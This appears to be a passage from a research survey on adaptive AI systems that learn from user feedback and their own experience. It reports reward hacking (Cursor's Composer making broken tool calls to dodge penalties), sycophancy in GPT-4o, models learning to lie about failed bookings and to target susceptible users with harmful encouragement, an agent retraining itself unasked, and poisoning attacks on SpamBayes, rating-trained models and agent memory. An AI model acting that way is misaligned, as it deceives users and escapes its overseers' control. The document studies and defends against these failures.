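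OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

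A small change in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores flattery 0.02 lower than frankness, while users' ratings score it 0.08 higher. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, flattery's advantage is

0.08w − 0.02(1 − w) = 0.1w − 0.02

This is negative when w is below 20% and positive when w is above 20%. If the odds of flattery start even, a thousand updates with η = 1 would move them to 148 to 1 against when w is 15%, and to 148 to 1 in favour when w is 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a useful extra signal could reverse what a model learns.

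OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that raised ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

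After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI retrained the model and gave everyone the same new version, so this was not a case of live learning. It is still relevant to adaptive agents because users' reactions helped produce the fault, and the fault took about three days to notice. A system that updated every five hours would have produced about 14 more versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. OpenAI could end the problem by restoring one earlier version, which would not have been possible if each user's agent had learned to flatter separately. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it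 had no evidence of a general increase.

### Products that train on live use

Cursor runs a much faster loop. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that Cursor trains the model on which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

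They illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by staying silent when p is below 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but the result was similar. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted slightly more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

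Composer, Cursor's programming agent, does larger jobs than Tab, and its reward was easier to exploit. It often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the probability of success is p. A valid attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half, so a discarded attempt, which earns 0, is better. The same calculation usefully limits Tab's suggestions, but it gave Composer a way to avoid hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

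Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This is harder to recognise as a fault because questions are often helpful. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate would have dropped steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. The argument is fair for programming, where people can often tell whether code works. In one live comparison, 2.28% more of the agent's edits remained in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But Cursor found the disappearing edits through its monitoring, and it had to know that fewer edits were a bad sign. Users are also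 less likely to object to a reply that pleases them, and code with a hidden security flaw may count as a success for years because it stays in place.

Feedback will probably slow as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users now typically react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect people to return to future agents only every few hours. This would give fewer but clearer reactions, because users would be judging a finished job.

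### Training a chatbot on hearts

Meta tested how far a simple sign of approval could take a general chatbot. Users of Meta AI can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on any reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Then they gave the heart reward three different weights and tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

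| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts therefore started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

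Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while the lower helpfulness could affect every conversation. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals because people seldom give them hearts. Filtering the data barely improved this, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter it. They considered the middle version a reasonable compromise.

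Another Meta team used such signals less. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators who compared replies. It ended up using only two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and only to help select training examples.

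Their twelfth version still went wrong. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When real users tried it, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis. The team concluded that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

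Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. But engagement was the goal from the start, and each test lasted seven days. The twelfth version looked like a failure because people used it less, so a version that made lonely users more dependent on their characters could have looked like a success.

### When only a few users are susceptible

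Average user approval can also hide harm to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on the approval of simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and reacted better to the false report. A chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement.

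In another test of the therapist, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The odds formula explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users prefer flattery by 0.70 to 0.62, and everyone else prefers frankness by the same margin. If a model can tell the groups apart, it can learn different odds for each. After 50 updates, starting from even odds, the small group gets flattery 98.2% of the time and the others 1.8%. The overall share of flattery falls from 50% to 3.7%, so a test on average users would show a large improvement.

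The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

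These experiments used small models and invented users, some of whom Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Later training on real people has produced milder faults, including needless goodbyes from Meta's model and needless questions from Composer. This is somewhat reassuring about typical behaviour, but less so about susceptible minorities, because the published results are mostly averages. In Meta's test, the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations, where harmful encouragement would also be hardest to distinguish from kindness. An agent can also pick up shortcuts from its memory without retraining, such as offering refunds because past refunds earned high ratings.

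### Tay

Some users deliberately approve of harmful replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which someone got a model to ignore its safety training and then praised the result. That person may have had no interest in changing the model, but a system that trained on the praise would still have learned from it.

The best-known case of hostile teaching is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (*Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, IBTimes UK).

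Some of Tay's worst posts required no learning. Users found that it would repeat a message if they told it to, and a frozen program with that feature would have done the same. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users but went on to generate offensive posts of its own. Even those could have come from its original training data or from earlier messages in the conversation, which a frozen chatbot also reads.

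Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. The BBC, in *Tay*, noted that Lee did not explain exactly what the vulnerability was. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again during testing on 30 March, and it posted messages about drugs. Tay is good evidence that a public chatbot will attract people who want to make it misbehave, but it is weak evidence about live learning, because Microsoft never published enough to show how much Tay had learned from those people.

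### Teaching a spam filter to hide real mail

Eight years earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had measured hostile teaching in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They studied SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, and assumed that an organisation would retrain the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail the organisation received. Their attacker could send spam but could not tamper with the filter or change any labels.

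SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some smoothing, the score is

P(w) = H·S(w) / (H·S(w) + S·H(w))

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and S(w) and H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. Suppose a company has trained the filter on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 100 legitimate ones and 5 spam ones. Its score is 5/105, or about 0.05. If 101 new spam messages all contain the word, the score rises to 0.51, and "invoice" no longer suggests that a message is legitimate.

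The attack does this to many ordinary words at once. When attack messages made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most people would be better off without it. The 1% figure somewhat understates the attacker's effort, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

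In a narrower attack, the attacker tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the target message's words changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases. The victim's other mail could still arrive normally, so the victim would have little reason to suspect anything.

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before learning from it. They trained small filters with and without the message, compared the filters' mistakes on 50 other messages, and rejected the message if including it increased mistakes too much. In a preliminary experiment, the test caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack because the targeted message had not arrived yet and so was not among the 50.

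Their other defence adjusted the scores at which the filter classifies a message as spam. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", leaving people to sort it themselves.

#### Votes from a single user

Language models that learn from ratings have a similar weakness. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could change a model for everybody by getting it to sometimes produce false statements and then upvoting those replies. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without the malicious votes. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

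The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. The word scores in SpamBayes help explain why. Thousands of extra messages that never mention invoices do not restore the score of "invoice". Similarly, ordinary ratings of recipes and holiday plans do not contradict a false claim about the stock market. Honest feedback can also be scarce. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 replies, a million replies would produce about 1,000 hearts, so one person could supply a noticeable fraction of them.

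The attack was weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The model began to state false facts only when half of its 10,000 training examples were malicious, and then in 16% of answers. But a habit it already had was easier to strengthen. With 200 malicious examples out of 2,000, it used an insecure coding pattern in 60% of its programs. The training method also mattered. When trained with another common method, the model gave the false claim in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of written answers, although Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable. They tested small open models, so the results do not show how well commercial companies' safeguards would work.

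### Learning only from trusted users

An obvious response is to learn only from people who have earned trust. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of identifying them. Their program learned to recognise abusive messages from 200 examples that users had labelled as safe or unsafe. In the tests that included trolls, half the users were trolls.

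The filters trained a model on some of the data and compared its predictions with the labels on the rest. They could then drop individual messages whose labels looked wrong, drop users who disagreed with the model too often, or do both. These were the final error rates:

| What the program learned from | No trolls | Trolls who gave wrong labels 80% of the time | Trolls who sent only subtle abuse, labelled "safe" |
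|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages removed | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both removed | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll messages removed, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages cut the error from 31% to 12% when trolls simply gave wrong labels, but 46% of what this filter removed was honest data. Even perfect removal of the trolls' data left an error of 8%, double the rate without trolls, because the program had fewer examples to learn from.

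In the last column, these filters made matters worse. The filter has to learn what abuse looks like from the same data it is checking, and here much of the abuse was labeled "safe". The version that removed individual messages caught only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the messages it removed were correctly labeled. A filter like this tends to favor users who agree with the model, so it is least useful when the model has already learned the wrong thing. It could also exclude an honest user whose experience is unusual.

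A maker can avoid guessing by hiring annotators it trusts, as Meta did for its characters. This makes hostile votes much less likely, and a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it cannot tailor its flattery to that person. But paid annotators can still prefer agreeable answers, and they are expensive. Expert annotators also may not share ordinary users' priorities, which is why Han and colleagues used hearts instead. And an annotator could not have told Gmail which messages a particular person wanted to read first.

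Another approach is to accept feedback from everyone and calculate how much damage an attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guaranteed limits on this damage for attackers who adjust their data as the system learns, and tests these limits on a reward model for helpfulness. That model is a weighted sum of text features, which is far easier to analyse than a large language model whose weights are all being updated.

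A stranger can influence what a personal assistant learns even if its user never gives it a wrong correction. Ines is the only person who corrects her assistant, and its makers have every reason to believe her, but other people write the mail it learns from. The attack on SpamBayes worked even when every label was right, because the hostile messages really were spam.

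## How language-model agents lose safe behaviour as they gather experience

A language-model agent can become less safe even when nobody attacks it and every rating it receives is honest. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution, meaning harmful drift caused by an agent's own self-improvement. In September 2025 they published tests of agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow, often while doing harmless work such as fixing software bugs. They found unsafe behaviour with all four kinds of change, but some of the experiments are more convincing than others.

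### Why harmless work can weaken refusals

Companies usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests late in its training. Shao and colleagues suspect that the effects of this training are shallow and easily lost. If the model then trains itself on programming puzzles, it earns a reward for each correct answer. No puzzle calls for a refusal, so the model loses no reward if it stops refusing harmful requests. The same weights produce its refusals and its code, so changes that improve its code can also weaken its refusals.

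Memory can have a similar effect even when the weights stay the same. An agent that saves notes on its finished tasks collects examples of doing what it was asked. If one request in 1,000 calls for a refusal, the chance that the agent's first 300 notes include no such request is 0.999^300, or about 74%. An agent that reads those notes before responding to a harmful request sees only examples of completing tasks.

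Notes can also add up. In an invented example, the odds that an agent refuses a harmful request are 99 to 1, and each note it reads divides those odds by three:

| Notes read | Odds of refusing | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.41 to 1 | 29% |

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the more notes an agent built on GPT-4o read before each task, the more often it behaved unsafely, even though every note came from a harmless task. A tester who tried only one note would see almost no change.

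### Models that train on their own tasks

In a method called Absolute-Zero, a language model sets itself programming problems and then trains on its attempts to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so the method needs no outside data. Shao and colleagues compared four published Absolute-Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely before and after self-training, and the share of requests for malicious software that it refused:

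| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

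Other language models judged the replies. The smallest model gave 18 more unsafe replies to HarmBench's 400 requests, which could be partly chance. It also gave about 1,300 more unsafe replies to SALAD-Bench's 21,000-plus requests, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance. Safety fell in all 14 comparisons.

None of these models was very safe to begin with. The Base models had not had the usual training as assistants, and even the Coder models refused only about a third of the malware requests. The results are therefore stronger evidence about models whose safe behaviour is already weak than about well-protected commercial models. But safety also declined in a version of Llama 3.1 that had been trained as an assistant and then learned from planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated.

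Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested the models on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe replies gradually fell.

They found larger changes in SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. On 140 risky tasks, it completed the unsafe action 39.5% of the time before this practice and 55.3% afterwards. On tasks involving phishing websites, the figure rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. When asked to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, the trained agent opened an image editor and started the task. Some of the rise could reflect greater skill, because completing an unsafe task takes competence. However, GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the agent as intending unsafe actions more often in most categories. In one category, tasks involving reCAPTCHA, the test websites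 use to keep out automated visitors, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each category had about 14 tasks on average, so results for single categories are weak evidence either way.

An agent can train itself even when no one asks it to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a security report from September 2026, describes a coding agent that retrained and replaced the model it ran on while doing routine maintenance.

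### Notes from fifty programming problems

The fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% described earlier comes from Shao and colleagues' memory experiment. They had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, work through 50 real software faults three times and condense what it learned into notes. They then sent it 160 requests for malicious code. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0, for a clear refusal, to 10, for working malware.

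Without the notes, the agent refused 159 of 160 requests and produced a harmful result for the other one. With the notes, it refused 87 and produced harmful results for 33, raising the rate of harmful completions from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 40 replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The scoring scale covers such cases, including irrelevant code and programs with important parts missing.

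The notes may not be the only cause of the drop in refusals, because the agent's instructions also changed. In the first test, the instructions described it only as a helpful coding assistant. In the second, they also invited it to use strategies from earlier successes to help complete the current task, which itself encourages the agent to complete it. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it refused 107 requests. The wording therefore matters a good deal, but the agent still refused 52 fewer requests than in the first test.

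The second prompt was also longer, and language models can behave worse on longer prompts. Shao and colleagues did not test replacing the notes with other text of the same length.

Zhao and colleagues did. Their agents first completed harmless tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated household, saved notes on them, and then received harmful tasks. In the control test, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and made the general instructions longer by the same amount. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out, as judged by GPT-4o:

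| Model and setting | No notes | Notes | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, web | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B, web | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, web | 65% | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, household | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
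| Qwen3-235B, household | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, household | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Length explains little of the increase. The control, which used longer instructions, isn't perfect, because more detailed instructions might make an agent more careful. Two models carried out fewer harmful household tasks with the longer instructions than they had at the start. Replacing the real notes with unrelated ones would have been a closer comparison.

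In another experiment, the agents used a set of notes that stayed fixed during the test. Harmful behaviour increased in all 21 combinations of seven models and three safety tests. Some increases were small, such as from 56.6% to 58.4%, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce an increase in every combination.

#### Unwilling or unable

An agent may avoid harm because it refuses a request or because it fails at the task. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which notes had turned a safe result into an unsafe one, and sorted them by cause. In some, the notes had mainly taught the agent the right output format, so it could now finish a task it had previously failed. These made up 38.9% of the household cases that changed from safe to unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 26.5% for GPT-4o. The harm is just as real, but the agent had been safe only because it couldn't complete the task, so these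 cases don't show that it had stopped refusing.

Most of the other cases involved general habits, such as opening something and putting an object inside, or steps that are harmless in one setting but dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame.

When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, harmful behaviour rose early and did not return to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

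#### How closely the tests resemble real products

The agents in these experiments were research systems with short instructions. Commercial programming agents such as Claude Code also read their own notes, but they may have filters, permission checks and a person approving risky actions. The requests in the experiments were also unusual, since few people ask an assistant to write a virus after months of fixing bugs with it. A more likely danger is that notes from routine work lead an agent to carry out a doubtful request it would otherwise have refused, such as clearing out a shared folder that somebody else still needs.

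Companies have also replaced many of the models in both studies with newer ones. Zhao and colleagues' experiments are still a useful replication because they used different agents and tasks and controlled for length. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included memory and tool misevolution in a broader risk assessment, which compares models' unsafe responses with and without accumulated memory.

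Personal facts about a user can also weaken refusals. Chen and colleagues describe PS-Bench, a test in which true, harmless memories make a harmful request look innocent. Removing the push to complete tasks would not solve this, because the agent has misjudged what the user wants.

### Shortcuts from past success

Memory can also change how an agent handles ordinary requests. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models a record of past interactions and then a new request. A customer-service agent whose record linked refunds with high ratings gave refunds to people who had not asked for them. In a medical case where the patient had been shot, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

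The models made such mistakes in 71.8% of cases on average when they had the record, and never without it. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

These figures come from 40 cases in which the researchers wrote the memories by hand, with three successes and three failures in each record. In the customer-service prompt, they also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and said that the memory would show how often each action had succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that models will follow a misleading record, but not how often an agent would produce one from its own experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as a judge, and its instructions gave a needless refund as an example of the fault to look for, although a person judged the replies too.

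In a smaller experiment, Shao and colleagues let an agent build its own record over 100 simulated customer conversations and tested the agent on ten questions every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Sometime after round 50, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A single event seems to have been enough to cause this collapse, whereas safety declined gradually during self-training.

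Under the rating instructions published with this experiment, a simulated customer is supposed to give a high score only to a salesperson who lies about what a drone can do, and to mark down one who admits its limits. These instructions do not fit the refund scenario, so that run may have used different ones. If an agent learned to lie from such ratings, the problem would be the feedback signal rather than its memory, which would be working as intended. A chatbot that learns flattery from users' approval has the same problem.

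### Tools that carry a flaw forward

Some agents write small programs and keep them for later tasks. Shao and colleagues tested this practice with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a folder and could write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file with a path leading outside the folder. A safe tool would reject that path because the file could overwrite something important.

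Across eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the agent's handling of the second task as unsafe in 65.5% of cases. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent had left out a check that the new situation needed.

The experiment did not include agents that write fresh code for every task, which might make the same mistakes just as often. When an agent keeps a tool, a flaw in it recurs every time the agent uses it, including in tasks where the flaw matters more. In another case, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postal codes that could identify the patients.

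Agents can also adopt tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The instructions told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, and the most cautious model refused 7.28% of the samples. When the instructions asked for a safety check, the same model refused 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. Both models could recognise much of the malicious code when asked to check, but they still accepted almost a third of the samples.

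### A better workflow with fewer refusals

An agent can stop refusing requests it used to refuse just by choosing among several answers. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the workflow that performs best, to improve an agent's results on ordinary programming exercises. The first workflow wrote one answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow wrote three answers separately, then used an ensemble step to produce the final answer from them.

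Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although the underlying model did not change. The ensemble step tended to select the more detailed answer, which is sensible for programming exercises but, for malware requests, meant selecting working code over a harmless imitation.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each attempt independently refuses with probability 0.363, and the ensemble step always prefers code to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts do:

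0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. In practice, three attempts at the same request tend to agree more often than they do in this calculation, which would leave more refusals. Other parts of the new workflow therefore probably reduced refusals too. Still, a maker could test the model, find it unchanged, and overlook a step that discards most of its refusals.

### How much the remedies recovered

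Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. They gave a self-trained model some further safety training, told agents to treat memories as references, and asked the ensemble step to pay attention to safety:

| What had changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Harmful requests handled safely | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
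| Memory of programming work | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory of past successes | Bad decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Extra safety training looks best, but its gain was 13 replies out of 400, and a model that keeps training itself would presumably need it again. The other remedies are only a few sentences of instructions, so the amount of safety they recovered is encouraging, though none of them restored the original level.

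If notes about completed tasks make an agent more likely to act, notes about refusals might make it less likely to. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to an agent's memory. Notes of completing those tasks made the agent's behaviour even more harmful, while notes of refusing them kept the harm down, even when the two were mixed. But the agent with refusal notes failed more harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse, and a developer who measured only harmful behaviour would miss this.

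Developers could reject some bad versions by running statistical tests before each update, provided they test the agent with the memory, tools and workflow it will have in use. They would still have to work out which piece of experience caused a failure.

### From a note to a standing rule

Chen and colleagues argue that even legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, in more situations or with more authority than its source justified.

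Suppose Ines is on the phone with a courier about a late parcel. She types to her email assistant, "Skip the courier's messages today, I'm talking to them." The assistant does so, saves a memory that evening, and a week later turns the memory into a rule:

| Form | Content | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | Skip the courier's messages today | The courier, for one day | The assistant follows a direct request |
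| Memory | Ines doesn't need the courier's messages | The courier, indefinitely | The language model reads it as advice and can ignore it |
| Standing rule | Mark delivery companies' messages as read | Every delivery company, indefinitely | Code carries it out every time |

In February, another delivery company writes that it will close Ines's account unless she confirms her address. The assistant marks the message as read, and she misses it.

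The memory left out the word "today" and the reason for the request. The rule then applied a remark about one courier to a whole industry and turned advice into an automatic action. The rule seemed to work well because nobody complained for weeks. Nobody had lied to the assistant, and a filter looking for harmful text would have passed all three versions.

Chen and colleagues propose checking a lesson each time its role becomes more lasting, general or powerful. They would verify that someone authorised the new role, the original limits still hold, the agent has kept the evidence against the lesson, and someone can trace the lesson to its source. Ines authorised only one day of silence from one company, so this rule should have failed the check.

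It helps if agents store each memory with its source. Chen and colleagues describe AuthMem-Bench, in which agents receive the same statement from different sources, only one of which has the right to permit a certain action. An agent that drops the source when it tidies its memory can no longer tell whether the action was permitted. Adding the source in words reduced forbidden actions but did not eliminate them. Ordinary code can enforce simple limits more reliably. For example, if a permission is valid only today, code can delete it from the agent's memory at midnight.

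Checking memories one at a time can miss a problem. In an attack called EvoBreak, each stored experience is harmless on its own, but together they weaken the agent's refusals.

### Removing the cause and everything that came from it

When Ines complains, her assistant's makers might block it from hiding any message about closing an account. That would have kept the February message visible. But it would leave the assistant's existing rule for hiding messages in place, so the assistant would still hide messages about a price rise or a customs charge.

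Deleting the rule may not be enough either, because the assistant could write it again the next night from the memory behind it. If Ines deletes only the memory, the rule stays in effect. By then the assistant may also have shared the rule with a colleague's assistant, or used it to write a summary of her preferences. All of these derive from her remark, and any that remain could cause the mistake to recur.

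A full repair has to find every memory and rule derived from the remark. The assistant's makers could trace these if it had recorded what each one came from. Some rules should be kept in part. For example, if Ines had separately asked the assistant to hide one delivery company's adverts, it should rebuild a narrower rule from that request.

Finding every descendant is unlikely when records are incomplete. With 12 descendants and a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.9^12, or about 28%.

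Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself and a tested way to return it to an earlier safe state. Rolling back removes everything in the agent that came from a harmful change, whether or not it was logged, but it can't change a rule in a colleague's assistant or a document the agent has already sent.

Experiments on attacks show that what an agent derives from planted material can survive after that material is removed. Chen and colleagues report on SkillJack, an attack in which someone plants misleading records that the agent turns into a skill (a reusable procedure). After the original records were deleted, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded. In another attack, EVOMAL, the agent imitates a planted skill and saves its own version under a new name. Removing the planted skill but trusting everything the agent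 wrote itself leaves that copy in place.

An agent may still be unsafe after a repair even if it shows no visible harm. In SkillMisevo-Bench, which follows the skills that agents write, all 21 agent set-ups produced unsafe skills. Nineteen later retrieved them, and 15 still showed harm in a new session. An unsafe skill does nothing until a task calls for it, so the other six may just not have been given such a task. Developers can also easily misdiagnose the problem, because a poisoned memory can produce the same bad answer as a badly trained model. They might retrain the model at great expense and then connect it to the same poisoned memory.

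Most of the evidence in the 683 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed concerns the stages before repair, such as keeping bad information out of memory, controlling when an agent retrieves it and blocking the resulting action. This leaves the gaps mentioned earlier, in repairing what an agent has derived from bad information and in testing agents that have resumed learning. Many of the attacks date from 2026, so research on repair may not have caught up yet.

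Chen and colleagues also found no general test for whether a memory, a rule and a skill have the same influence on an agent. Searching for similar wording is a poor substitute, because Ines's remark and the rule that came from it share only the word "messages". Her assistant's makers could instead test its behaviour by sending it the February message again after the repair, and once more after it has spent a few weeks learning from her mail.

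## What users expect and fear from systems that adapt

Ines can't run such tests herself. She decides what to leave to her assistant using a mental model, her working idea of what it will do and when it will fail. If the assistant were frozen, she would have years to get that idea right. Because it adapts, she also has to work out how her own actions will change it.

People expect at least four things of a system like this, and each expectation has a matching fear:

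| Expectation | Fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It will learn what I mean | It will copy what I did and miss the reason | Ines skips one courier's messages for a day, and the assistant hides mail from every delivery company |
| It will stay predictable | It will change while I am relying on it | Invoices that went to Bills on Monday go elsewhere on Tuesday |
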